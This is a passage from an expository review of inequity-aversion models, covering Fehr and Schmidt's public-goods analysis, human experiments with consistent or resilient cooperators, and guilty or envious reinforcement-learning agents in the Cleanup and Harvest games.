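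The 61 per cent figure depends heavily on the β assigned to the fairest players. Shaked pointed out that the ultimatum game, the bargaining game on which the mixture is based, allows any β from 0.5 upwards for these players, and that at 0.59 the calculation would fail completely because a + β would fall below 1. Fehr and Schmidt conceded in their reply that 0.6 is "just sufficient, but very tight". Shaked also noted that the proposition requires everyone except the enforcers to be wholly selfish, whereas the mixture includes people with a little envy and guilt. That seems less damaging, since such people would also lose tokens by free riding. Years later, in *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked still maintained that the data did not support the claims made for inequity aversion. By then the dispute was about how well the model fits experiments with people, not whether the propositions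 are true.

### What a lone enforcer depends on

The proposition assumes that all players know each other's preferences. If they don't, a selfish player's choice depends on how likely it thinks an enforcer is to be present. In the example above, if everyone else contributes, free riding earns 26 tokens without an enforcer and 14.33 with one, compared with 20 for contributing. A selfish player who cares only about its average payoff therefore contributes if it puts the chance of an enforcer above 51 per cent. If it thinks the chance is lower, it free rides, even when the group has an enforcer. Mistaken beliefs can also prevent cooperation in the game without punishment. With a = 0.4, five players who could all sustain contributions will contribute nothing if each is convinced that one of the others is a free rider.

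Equilibrium analysis also assumes that every player already makes the best reply to what the others do. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their model therefore cannot explain how play changes over time. A selfish learner doesn't start out knowing that free riding brings punishment. It has to free ride and lose tokens, probably many times, and meanwhile somebody has to pay for the punishing. If the enforcer keeps contributing and punishes until all payoffs are equal, the five players end up with these amounts:

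| Free riders among the four selfish players | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens left for each of the five players | 20 | 14.33 | 8.67 | 3 | −2.67 |

With two or more free riders, everyone ends up with fewer than the 10 tokens they would have if nobody contributed or punished. The enforcer also gets more utility from free riding than from persisting if it expects even one selfish player to free ride while the other three contribute. Contributing and punishing gives it a utility of 14.33, while free riding gives it 17.5 (22 tokens minus guilt). An enforcer that learns by trial and error may therefore learn to free ride before the selfish players learn to contribute.

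The negative result depends most on the assumption that players contribute only once and at the same time. Fehr and Schmidt show this with two players, one selfish and one fair-minded, where a + β > 1 for the fair-minded player. If they choose simultaneously, neither contributes. Suppose instead that the selfish player goes first, each player has 10 tokens, and a and β are both 0.6. If the selfish player contributes everything, the fair-minded player prefers to match it, because both then have 12, whereas keeping its tokens would give it 16 minus a guilt penalty of 6. If the selfish player keeps its tokens, the fair-minded player does too, and both have 10. The selfish player therefore contributes. If the fair-minded player goes first, cooperation fails, because the selfish player keeps its tokens whatever the other has done. When a game repeats, even players who don't care about fairness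 can cooperate to protect their reputations.

Players in the model cannot retaliate after being punished. If a free rider could take r tokens from the enforcer for each token it lost, punishing would cost the enforcer c + r per unit instead of c. With c = 0.1 and a limit of about 0.20, retaliation of roughly one token for every ten would be enough to make the lone enforcer's threat not credible. A player who cares only about its tokens would not retaliate in the last stage of a game, but it might in a game that continues, if doing so stopped the enforcer from punishing again.

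Some players may also attack contributors out of spite because they like being ahead, which the formula represents as a negative β. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that a free rider would punish a contributor if the size of its negative β were at least (n − 1) × c / (1 − c). For four players that is 3 at c = 0.5 and 0.75 at c = 0.2, values they consider implausibly high. But this threshold falls with c, so a low c helps spiteful players as well as enforcers. The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest takes 1 from the player who fires it and 50 from the target, so c is 0.02, and the threshold for five players is only about 0.08.

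Even when all of these assumptions hold, full contribution is only one of many equilibria, because the same enforcers can support any common contribution from zero to everything. If nobody contributes, all players have the same number of tokens, so an enforcer envies no one and doesn't punish. It wouldn't start contributing alone either, since that would leave it with fewer tokens than everyone else. A lone enforcer can keep a group at full contribution, but the model includes no mechanism for moving a group there from zero.

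Fehr and Schmidt expect players to settle on full contribution because it is the most efficient outcome and gives everyone the same payoff. Shaked asks why contributing zero or half should be any less natural, since those also give equal payoffs. In their reply, *On Inequity Aversion* (2009), Fehr and Schmidt argue that lower contributions don't count against their theory, because it allows every level from zero to the full endowment. In the same reply, they dismiss a rival account based on social norms because an approach "consistent with any outcome explains nothing". That criticism partly applies to their own account of the punishment game, although their theory does specify who has to be in the group. The equal-payoff argument also requires the public good to be worth the same to everyone. When it is worth much more to some players, Fehr and Schmidt predict that even punishment will not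 sustain cooperation.

### When a minority sways the majority

Camerer and Fehr's *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* (2006) explains such results in general terms. A fair-minded minority can produce a cooperative outcome if its behaviour gives the selfish majority an incentive to cooperate, and a selfish minority can produce an uncooperative outcome if its behaviour gives the fair-minded majority an incentive to copy it. The number of players of each type matters less than how each type's best choice depends on what the others do.

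Actions are strategic complements if a player gains more from taking an action when more of the others take it. They are strategic substitutes if it then gains less. The public-goods game without punishment shows why only one type is open to influence. With five players and a = 0.6, let the inequity-averse ones have α = 1 and β = 0.9, as before. The change in a player's utility from contributing a token is then:

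| Other players who contribute a token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish player | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Inequity-averse player | −1.40 | −0.93 | −0.45 | +0.03 | +0.50 |

Inequity-averse players have more reason to contribute when others do, and two free riders are enough to turn their gain from contributing into a loss. Selfish players have the same incentive to free ride however many others contribute. The selfish players' choices therefore influence the inequity-averse players, but not the other way around. A credible enforcer reverses this by making free riding less profitable than contributing, which gives selfish players a reason to contribute too.

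Competition can give a selfish minority the same power. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a market in which one player proposes how to split a sum and several others compete to accept the offer. If one of these responders will accept anything, the others cannot prevent an unequal split by refusing. Even very envious responders then accept low offers, because they would rather have some of the money than none. If a single player could destroy the whole sum, its dislike of inequality would affect the split. Withholding a contribution is a weak sanction for a similar reason. It reduces every other player's payoff by the same amount, whether or not they contributed, while punishment can single out a free rider.

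A prosocial minority can sometimes get selfish players to cooperate without punishing anyone. Suppose that five players can each pay 3 tokens to join a project, and that everyone who joins receives 8 if at least three do. A selfish player who expects nobody else to join stays out. If two prosocial players are certain to join, a selfish player earns 5 by joining and nothing by staying out, so all three selfish players join. The two prosocial players have made joining profitable for the selfish ones, which they could not do in the public-goods game.

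Camerer and Fehr take each person's preferences as given and ask how the rules of the game combine them. In Bosworth, Snower and Singer's (2016) model, whether players' actions are complements or substitutes also shapes their motives. If that is right, the same person might be more selfish in one game than in another, and counting selfish and fair-minded players beforehand would be less informative.

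When actions are substitutes, the majority offsets what the minority does. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough, a selfish player gains by volunteering only if nobody else does. A prosocial player who always volunteers provides the benefit but removes the selfish players' reason to provide it. Cleanup appears similar, at least on the payoffs measured with human players, which showed greed but no fear. A prosocial minority there could keep the river clean but leave the selfish players with less reason to clean it.

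## Human groups with a minority of cooperators

Experimenters can measure how people respond to one another's contributions and compare groups with and without a committed cooperator, but they can't choose how much guilt or envy their volunteers feel. A few cooperators seem to change how other people behave, but often not enough to make up for what the cooperators lose by contributing.

### Partial matching

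Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 students in Zurich play the four-person token game, in which each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every player. In one part, the students filled in a table of what they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. In the other part, they played ten rounds in groups reshuffled each round. Based on the tables, 55 per cent of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23 per cent were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 12 per cent gave more up to a point and then less, and 10 per cent fitted no pattern.

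Free riders were a minority, yet contributions fell in all six sessions. They started at about 8 tokens and dropped by roughly 0.64 tokens a round. Fischbacher and Gächter's explanation is that most people match others only partly. The average table comes close to

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × (average contribution of the other three)

If the others give 8 tokens, the average person gives 4.4, and a group of such people would end up at about 1.7. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who matched exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed near 8. They conclude that free riders only speed up a decline that would happen anyway. The average table includes the free riders' zeros, so it can't show on its own what would happen without them. Removing the zeros raises the slope, the increase in a person's contribution for each extra token the others give, only to about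 0.55, and contributions would still fall to about 2.8 tokens.

A single free rider would also make cooperation collapse even among perfect matchers. Suppose three players each give the average of what the other members gave in the previous round, while the fourth gives nothing. The three matchers' contributions then fall by a third every round, from 20 tokens each to 2.6 after five rounds.

A committed contributor, by contrast, raises what the others give. If one player always gives 20 tokens and the other three follow the average table, those three settle at 5.3 tokens each, compared with 1.3 if the first player gave nothing. The contributor earns 14.3 tokens, so it is exploited whether the baseline is the 29.1 that each of the others earns, the 21.6 it could have earned by free riding, or the 20 it would have if nobody contributed. In the ten actual rounds, however, people's contributions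 followed their expectations of others more closely than their tables implied. If that reflects a response to generosity, and not just that optimists give more, the other three would settle at about 10 tokens each, and the contributor would earn roughly as much as it would by free riding.

### One consistent contributor

*Suckers or Saviors?* (Weber and Murnighan, 2008) looked for consistent contributors, defined as people who contributed in every round, in Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman's data from 80 participants, most of them economics students. Participants played in groups of four. In each round they either kept 60 cents or contributed by buying a marker that paid 40 cents to every member, including the buyer. Weber and Murnighan analyzed 35 groups that had played for six rounds and found at least one consistent contributor in nine of them.

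In the last four rounds, the other members of those nine groups bought an average of 1.96 markers each, compared with 1.34 in groups without a consistent contributor. (The paper reports a difference of 60 per cent, but these means give 46 per cent.) Consistent contributors earned $7.45, less than their groupmates' $8.08 but more than the $5.93 earned in the other groups. If nobody had ever bought a marker, everyone would have earned $3.60.

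Weber and Murnighan conclude that consistent contributors bear no apparent cost and often gain. This is true when they are compared with members of other groups, but those members didn't face the choice of whether to keep contributing in a group like the contributor's. Each marker costs its buyer 20 cents net, or 80 cents over the last four rounds. If three groupmates each buy 0.62 more markers, the contributor receives 74 cents. So even if the contributor caused that whole difference, contributing in those rounds paid about as well as never contributing.

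Consistent contributors may also be a result of a group's cooperation rather than its cause, since someone who cooperates only while others do will buy a marker every round in a cooperative group. Weber and Murnighan therefore also manipulated whether a group contained a consistent contributor, and report that having one led the others to contribute more. Kellogg Insight's *Consistent Contributors*, a summary from Murnighan's business school, adds that competitively inclined people responded as well as cooperative ones. This matters here because competitive people are probably closer to selfish learners.

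Their explanation is that steady contributions show the others what is normal in the group and reassure people who would cooperate if they weren't alone. This appears to require more than one other person in the group. In the two-person experiments that Weber and Murnighan review, people tended to exploit a partner who cooperated unconditionally. In a 1965 experiment by Lave, players who realised that their partner would never retaliate tended to switch to constant defection.

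### Resilient cooperators over a month

Cooperators who do retaliate seem to fare better when they play with one partner at a time. For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) recruited 113 people online, 94 of whom completed the experiment. Participants played 20 games a day on 20 consecutive weekdays. Each game lasted ten rounds and paired them with an anonymous, randomly chosen partner. In each round, both players earned 5 points if they both cooperated and 3 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 1.

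Most players came to cooperate until a round they had picked in advance, or until their partner defected, and then to defect for the rest of the game. During the first week they picked earlier and earlier rounds, trying to defect before their partners did, but then the drift stopped. From day 7 onwards, 36 of the 94 players hardly ever defected first, although they still stopped cooperating for the rest of a game once their partner had defected. Mao and colleagues call these players resilient cooperators.

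Resilience cost the resilient cooperators money, and they earned less than the other players every day from the second day on. Against a partner who defects from round nine, a resilient cooperator earns 44 points and the partner 50. If 40 per cent of players were resilient and all the others defected from round nine, the resilient players would average 46.4 points a game and the others 47.6. By the co-player baseline, the majority therefore exploited the resilient cooperators, but both groups did far better than the 30 points a game everyone would earn if all players always defected.

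The experiment didn't vary the share of resilient cooperators, so the evidence that they stopped the drift towards earlier defection comes from a simulation. Mao and colleagues mixed simulated resilient cooperators with selfish players, who counted the rules their past opponents had used and favoured whichever rule had the highest expected payoff. Without resilient cooperators, defection moved back to the first round within 400 games. When resilient cooperators made up 40 per cent of the players, most selfish players settled on defecting in one of the last three rounds, and cooperation remained stable for at least 4,000 games. When they made up less than about 10 per cent, cooperation eventually collapsed completely.

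The payoffs explain that threshold. If all selfish players defect from the first round, one that instead waits until round ten would earn 52 points rather than 34 against a resilient cooperator, and 28 rather than 30 against another selfish player. Waiting therefore earns more on average if more than one player in ten is resilient. With five rounds per game the share would have to exceed 20 per cent, and in a one-round game no share would be enough. Resilient cooperators can influence selfish players because a player who defects early loses their cooperation for the rest of the game. A free rider in the one-shot token game has no later cooperation to lose. Mao and colleagues leave testing for such a threshold in human groups to future experiments.

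### Punishing and being recognised

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000) and *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter let players of the token game pay to reduce each other's earnings. The threat of punishment alone immediately raised contributions from slightly more than half of the endowment to nearly 60 per cent, and players mostly punished free riders. In the 2002 experiments, cooperation flourished when people could punish and broke down when they couldn't, even though punishers paid to punish and gained nothing materially. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders. Because every member could punish, the results don't show whether a single punisher would have been enough.

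Hughes, Zhu and colleagues found that people playing Cleanup cooperated more when they could recognise one another. The 120 volunteers formed 24 groups of five, and each group played seven two-minute episodes in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and each person saw only their own bar.

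| Average per group and episode | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |
| Points earned | 1,227 | 982 |
| Turn-taking at the river (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Anonymous groups still did 85 per cent as much cleaning as identifiable groups, so Hughes, Zhu and colleagues seem to overstate the effect when they write that anonymity "destroys" cooperation. In both conditions, players could give up 4 points to fine another player 40. Being identifiable may therefore have increased cleaning partly by making free riders easier to fine, and not only through concern for reputation.

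People who cleaned more than their groupmates collected fewer apples than them, by about one apple for each step of cleaning above the group's average. But each additional step in the group's average was associated with 3.7 more apples per player. Groups with identifiable players shared the cleaning somewhat more evenly by taking turns, which statistically accounted for nearly 30 per cent of their advantage in points. The experiment did not fix who would clean, so it can't show how selfish players would respond to a permanent minority of cleaners.

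### Fairness or another motive

People who behave like the fair-minded players in Fehr and Schmidt's model may do so for other reasons. In the token game, the model predicts that if the other three players all give the same amount, an inequity-averse player will either match it exactly or give nothing, because guilt outweighs the cost of each token up to that amount or doesn't outweigh it at all. In Fischbacher and Gächter's tables, 32 of the 140 students always gave nothing and 13 matched exactly. Many of the others gave more as others gave more, but less than an exact match. This evidence is inconclusive because the tables showed only the average of the others' contributions. An inequity-averse player who suspected that one of the three was giving less might reasonably give less than the average.

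Inequity aversion also does not easily explain the resilient cooperators. In the last round of a game, someone whose envy (α) is at least as strong as their guilt (β) would cooperate only if they thought their partner was more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. (With chance q, cooperating is better if q(6β − 2) exceeds (1 − q)(2 + 6α), and β is below 1.) Only about 40 per cent of players were reliably willing to cooperate to the end. A partner who had already cooperated for nine rounds was more likely to be one of them, so inequity aversion could still explain the resilient cooperators, but only if they were very optimistic about their partners. In the exit survey, some players mentioned the other person's welfare and some fairness or guilt. Others said cooperation was rational in such a long experiment, or gave no reason. Mao and colleagues decline to choose among these motives.

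In *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) concluded that people cooperate in repeated games mainly for the long-term payoff. They found that neither inequity aversion nor a concern for efficiency explained any of the common strategies better than the pursuit of money did. Their conclusion fits the majority in Mao and colleagues' study better than the resilient minority, who kept cooperating after weeks of earning less than others.

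Cooperation may not be a stable trait either. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, participants played eight versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moved first. Few second movers matched the first mover's choice, whether cooperation or defection, in all eight. Second movers were more likely to match when defecting would raise their own payoff less or lower the first mover's payoff more. Both social preferences and partly random choice could produce this pattern.

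### What people bring with them

These results may reveal little about learning agents, because people arrive with expectations and norms that agents lack. The experiments give this objection considerable support. On the first day of Mao and colleagues' experiment, more than 80 per cent of players cooperated in the first round. In Cleanup, groups did not earn significantly more in the last episode of either condition than in the first. Players had evidently learned what they needed from ordinary life and a short tutorial, which told them that dirt slows the growth of apples. They also began each episode with a clean river and a full orchard, so they never had to discover cleaning while earning nothing.

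Hughes, Zhu and colleagues' learning agents had a much harder start than the human participants. Each agent trained on 100 million steps, compared with 28,000 for a person, and every training episode began with a saturated river. To get the agents to cooperate as people did, the researchers showed them how much each player had cleaned and penalised them mainly for cleaning less than the group's average. The researchers acknowledge that this builds in a shared norm of cleaning. Every agent was penalised this way, so the model doesn't test whether a minority of cooperators can sustain cooperation. Being identifiable increased cleaning by 41 per cent among the agents and 18 per cent among people. People may have had reasons to clean that the agents lacked.

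People also seem willing to start afresh each day. Cooperation rose by about 17 percentage points in round nine and about 14 in round ten between the last game of one day and the first game of the next. A learner that had come to expect a higher payoff from defecting would still expect it the next day, and Mao and colleagues' simulation did not reproduce the increase.

Yet the selfish players in that simulation had no norms and still cooperated for most of each game when there were enough resilient cooperators. A minority can therefore give selfish agents a reason to cooperate even without shared norms. But the simulated players started with eleven rules and knew what each rule would earn against every other, whereas a learner that starts from nothing has to discover this by trial and error. The effect of Weber and Murnighan's consistent contributor depends even more on people's prior understanding,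 because others have to see the contributions as a sign of how the group ought to behave.

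## Agents that dislike being ahead, and why free riders exploit them

Guilt penalises an agent for being ahead of others. In Cleanup, a guilty agent can reduce this penalty by cleaning the river, because while it cleans it collects no apples and makes apples grow for everyone else.

### Five guilty agents at the river

An early version of *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) compared groups of five guilty agents in Cleanup with groups of five selfish learners trained with the same algorithm, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). The selfish groups failed to find a good outcome. In the guilty groups, two of the five agents consistently cleared large amounts of waste, and the collective return was high.

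The paper shows these returns as learning curves. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gives a return of 275 for inequity-averse agents in Cleanup, presumably for the guilty groups, since envy did not help in that game. The selfish A3C agents trained for that 2018 paper reached 89. The two numbers come from different training runs, so the threefold difference only roughly indicates the size of the effect.

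Guilt alone doesn't explain why two agents keep cleaning while three eat. The cleaners have fewer apples than the eaters, so they incur little or no guilt penalty, and one would expect the eaters to clean instead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues suggest that an agent has to learn to defect by exploring, and one that already cooperates may lose more while it is still bad at defecting than it would gain afterwards. If that is right, guilt may matter most early in training, before the agents have settled into roles.

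The timing of the penalty also matters. When Hughes, Leibo and colleagues delivered the guilt signal late, its benefit in Cleanup disappeared. A late penalty may arrive when the agent has already left the orchard for the river, in which case the update makes cleaning less likely instead of eating. This supports their view of guilt as an early warning, although a badly timed penalty would probably disrupt learning on any view. (In Harvest, even five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones.)

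Hughes, Leibo and colleagues write in one place that the population must contain "sufficiently many" guilty agents for cooperation, and in another that they must make up "a large proportion" of it, but they don't say how many of the five that is. For Cleanup, they describe results for five guilty agents, for selfish learners and for envious agents, who did not increase cooperation. They describe none for groups with one to four guilty agents, so it remains unclear at what number cooperation breaks down.

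### What the free riders gain

In a group of two guilty agents and three selfish learners, the river starts out saturated with waste and nobody can eat, so all five have the same score and there is no guilt penalty. Sooner or later some agent accidentally clears enough waste for apples to grow. A selfish learner that eats one receives a reward of 1, and its update makes it more likely to go to the orchard. A guilty agent that eats one receives the same reward minus a penalty for being ahead, which makes eating less attractive relative to cleaning.

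As the guilty agents clean more, the orchard fills up and each step spent there yields more reward. The selfish learners therefore get the most reward by staying there. Their reward contains no term for the cleaners' low scores, so it doesn't discourage this. The cleaners also have no reason to fire the fining beam, since guilt penalises only an agent's own lead.

A simpler game shows that guilt doesn't depend on what the beneficiary has done. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, with all the apples in the left one. The left agent could press a button that moved every uneaten apple to the right. Selfish learners had no reason to press it. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, although pressing it could only reduce their own extrinsic return and the agent on the right had done nothing to earn the apples.

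Still, a guilty agent's altruism depends on how many others it is ahead of. If an apple gives a reward of 1 and guilt subtracts 1.5 when the eater is ahead of all four companions, the apple is worth −0.5 overall. Once the three selfish learners pull ahead, a guilty agent that leaves the river to eat is ahead only of the other cleaner, so its penalty falls to a quarter of 1.5 and the apple is worth about +0.6. An agent that is behind everyone has no guilt penalty and learns from the same signal as a selfish learner. The free riders' lead thus removes the guilty agents' reason to clean, and the cleaning may not last.

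A guilty minority may drift back to the orchard until the river clogs up, in which case the free riders exploit them only for a while. Or they may get stuck as cleaners because they never learned to forage well, in which case the exploitation could continue for as long as the group plays. Measuring the returns for each type of agent would show which happens. In the reviews that NIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference, published with the paper, one referee asked for these payoffs in mixed groups. The referee also suggested that guilt is a bad idea for a designer who controls only some of the agents, because it makes those agents "very exploitable".

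### A threshold for guilt

A simple model of short-term payoffs, which is an illustration and not a result from any of the experiments, helps to explain why numbers matter. Over a short horizon, a cooperator collects c and a defector collects a larger amount d, because the benefits of cooperation have not arrived yet. If x of the N agents cooperate, a guilty defector is ahead of each of them by d − c, and its learning signal is

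d − β(d − c)x/N

(Dividing by N instead of N − 1 simplifies the algebra and doesn't change the counts in the table below.) A guilty cooperator is ahead of nobody and receives c. Cooperating is therefore better only if

β(d − c)x/N > d − c, which simplifies to x/N > 1/β

The size of the temptation, d − c, cancels out. With β = 2, a guilty agent prefers to cooperate only when more than half of the group already does. With β = 1 or less, it doesn't prefer to cooperate even when everyone else does. If nobody cooperates, there is no guilt whatever β is, so no agent in the model has a reason to go first.

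Selfish learners always defect over this short horizon, so if a share p of the group dislikes being ahead, the share that cooperates, x/N, can't exceed p. Cooperation can last only if pβ > 1.

With β = 0.05, the best guilt weight that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues found, this looks hopeless. But the penalty recurs until the running score has faded, so an apple that no other agent matches costs a total of

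β / (1 − γλ)

This total is the effective guilt weight. For β = 0.05, it exceeds 1 only if γλ is above 0.95. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues do not report their λ. *Fairness over Equality* uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, which gives the first row below.

| γλ | Effective weight of β = 0.05 | Guilty agents needed in a group of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.891 | 0.46 | five are not enough |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | five are not enough |
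| 0.96 | 1.25 | five |
| 0.97 | 1.67 | four |
| 0.98 | 2.50 | three |

Small changes in λ, and so in how quickly the scores fade, determine whether "sufficiently many" means three, four or all five members of the group. If anything, these counts are probably too low, because a learner discounts later penalties. At γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the effective weights in the last three rows by roughly a fifth to a third.

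Two guilty agents out of five could sustain each other's cooperation only if the effective weight were above 2.5. The guilt penalty for eating one apple while ahead of everyone would then be larger than the reward from two and a half apples.

However, the model leaves out that cleaning feeds the other agents, which makes it more attractive. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues argue that guilty agents quickly learn that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce their penalty, since it produces apples for agents that have fallen behind. With an effective weight of 0.46, an agent that is ahead of all four companions would benefit from giving up an apple if each of them gained at least 1.2. So guilt may work in Cleanup at weights that the threshold rules out. But this depends on who eats the extra apples, because those eaten by selfish learners already ahead of the cleaner do nothing to reduce its guilt.

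### When guilt stops agents from eating

Raising the guilt weight to make do with fewer guilty agents can backfire. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained inequity-averse agents of the 2018 kind in five-agent Cleanup with PPO, a newer actor-critic algorithm. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, the agents stopped eating and the group harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs, so the researchers had to use a weak penalty.

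One possible reason is that once the effective weight exceeds 1, an agent that is ahead of everyone lowers its learning signal by eating. Mohamed and colleagues blame the way the running scores treat cleaners. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner, so the eater is penalized for a gap that may soon close by itself.

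Their remedy is to judge the other agents partly by their prospects. Agent i replaces agent j's running score with

x_ij = e_ij + w × γ × V_i(o_j′), with w = (1 − γ) / (1 − γλ)

where o_j′ is what agent j observes next and V_i is agent i's own estimate of how much it could expect to earn from there. The factor w puts this long-run estimate on the same scale as the running score. The agents also no longer observe each other's rewards. Each one learns to predict its own reward and applies that prediction to what it sees the others do, so e_ij is an estimate too.

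With these changes, each of the five agents took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The group produced more than the inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards, and its poorest member earned more than twice as much as theirs. Each agent earned about 270 on average.

Agents that simply valued the others' rewards produced more in total but shared it unequally. In the most productive group that Mohamed and colleagues trained, every agent added the others' average outcome to its own reward. The five agents collected 1,530 apples, and the look-ahead group collected about 12 per cent fewer. But two of the five did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing throughout training. Jaques and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Cleanup when they rewarded agents for the whole group's return. In all the settings they tried, every group that scored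 more than 20 in total had at least one member that earned nothing.

A different fairness objective can also prevent this split. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) had each agent maximise a weighted sum of the logarithms of everyone's expected returns. The logarithm makes an extra apple count ten times as much for an agent with 5 apples as for one with 50. In a seven-agent Cleanup with short episodes of 100 steps, groups that weighted everyone's logarithm equally collected about 120 apples. Groups that maximised the plain sum of returns collected about 40, and only two of their seven agents learned to harvest.

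Xu and colleagues also varied how much weight the agents gave to the others. Results were best when agents weighted others 0.7 times as much as themselves, and worse when they weighted them 0.2 times as much or equally. Guilt may need a similar balance, because it can be too weak to get the river cleaned or so strong that nobody eats.

None of these groups contained a selfish learner, so they show only that agents can divide the work fairly when all of them have guilt or related preferences, which was already the least doubtful case. The look-ahead would probably do little against free riders, because a selfish learner ignores every comparison, however accurate.

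The look-ahead can fail even in a uniform group. In the experiments above, the agents saw the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted them to the 15-by-15 window of the original game, cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. The agents still estimated each other's rewards as accurately as before, but the value estimate now relied on a view of a different part of the map, so they reacted to gaps that did not exist. Removing the look-ahead restored some of the cooperation.

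### Guilt between unequal players

All of these preferences treat a lead in reward as something a player has gained by behaving selfishly. If players have unequal opportunities, a cooperator can be ahead of a defector, and guilt then points in the wrong direction. *Fairness over Equality* illustrates this with two prisoners, the second of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence. The table gives their sentences in years, with the first prisoner's sentence first:

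| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
|---|---|---|
| First prisoner cooperates | 1, 6 | 3, 5 |
| First prisoner defects | 0, 8 | 2, 7 |

Suppose both prisoners have guilt weight β and no envy, and each year in prison counts as −1. The first prisoner is always ahead. If the second cooperates, the first gets −1 − 5β from cooperating and −8β from defecting. If the second defects, the first gets −3 − 2β from cooperating and −2 − 5β from defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases once β exceeds one third.

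The second prisoner is always behind, so it never incurs a guilt penalty, and it defects. Guilt makes the first prisoner cooperate, so it serves three years instead of the two it would have served by defecting. The second serves five years instead of the seven it would have served if both had defected. The first prisoner is therefore exploited according to the switching and all-defect baselines, but not according to the co-player baseline, because its sentence is still the shorter one.

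The correction that *Fairness over Equality* proposes has three parts. First, agents compare each other's positions within their own ranges instead of comparing raw scores:

ê_i = (e_i − e_i^min) / (e_i^max − e_i^min)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest running scores agent i has had so far. Second, each agent has a multiplier that scales its guilt and envy weights, so that agents with more influence over the game can have stronger weights. Third, agents no longer need to know everyone's score at all times. They read the scores of agents they can see and get older information about the rest from those agents.

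In the prisoners' game, the first part of the correction is enough to turn an unconditional cooperator into one that cooperates only with cooperators. A prisoner who cooperates with a defector is now at 0, the bottom of its range, and the defector is at 1. The first prisoner therefore has no lead to feel guilty about and does better by defecting in return, whatever its β. If the second prisoner cooperates, defecting would put the first prisoner at 1 and the second at 0, and guilt can prevent this if β is above 1. A β above 1 is less extreme here than in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, because the gap is now a fraction of a range rather than a number of years.

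The experiments tested all three parts together. In one game, Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour penalises that agent. One agent received 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5, and the first also lost more when its partner took its coins. Selfish learners took every coin they could and ended up with an average return of about zero. Ordinary inequity aversion brought some cooperation but worked poorly, especially for the agent with the higher reward. With the correction, both agents learned to take only their own coins, and they learned faster.

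It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the fairer comparison, because the corrected agents differed from the uncorrected ones in the strength of their guilt as well as its direction. The multipliers in Coins were 4 for the worse-paid agent and 12 for the better-paid one, which raised their guilt weights from 0.1 to 0.4 and 1.2. Some increase was expected, because the new gaps are never larger than 1.

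*Fairness over Equality* did not test the correction in Cleanup, where measuring each agent against its own past could create a new problem by penalising agents that have always done badly. Suppose a cleaner's running score is 2, the highest it has ever been, while an eater's is 8 and has ranged from 0 to 10. After normalisation, the cleaner is at 1 and the eater at 0.8, so the cleaner counts as ahead and receives a guilt penalty.

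Other experiments have made Cleanup itself unequal. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) started two of four agents near the orchard and two near the waste in the river in every episode. Its training method, which adjusts the agents' updates for fairness, brought all four to roughly similar returns. Comparing raw rewards would penalise the orchard agents for a lead that comes partly from where they started, and could push them to walk to the river when the other two were already next to it.

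Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 instead of 1 to two of their five agents. Whichever preference the group had, these two ate about as many apples as the others and got about twice the return. Equal returns would have required them to eat half as many apples as the others, and they didn't learn to do this in any group.

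## Agents that dislike being behind, and how one punisher can restrain a group

Envy, unlike guilt, gives an agent a reason to use the fining beam. Selfish learners ignore other agents' scores, but they respond to a fine that takes 50 from their own reward.

### One envious agent in Harvest

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Harvest, with either all five envious or only one. Groups with envious agents did better than selfish groups on collective return, apples eaten and sustainability, and the improvement was much larger than the small one from five guilty agents. A single envious agent was enough to make the orchard last, by fining the agents that over-harvested.

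When a selfish agent strips a patch, its running score rises above the envious agent's, and the envious agent's learning signal immediately falls. If the envious agent then fires the beam, the target loses 50 points and the envious agent loses only 1. This shrinks the envy penalty on the same step, so the update makes the envious agent more likely to fire the next time another agent pulls ahead. An apple is worth 1 point, so picking loses the target points on average once more than one pick in 50 draws a fine. Because the fine comes soon after the picking, it gives the selfish agent a reason to hold back even if it hasn't worked out that the orchard will be bare in several hundred steps.

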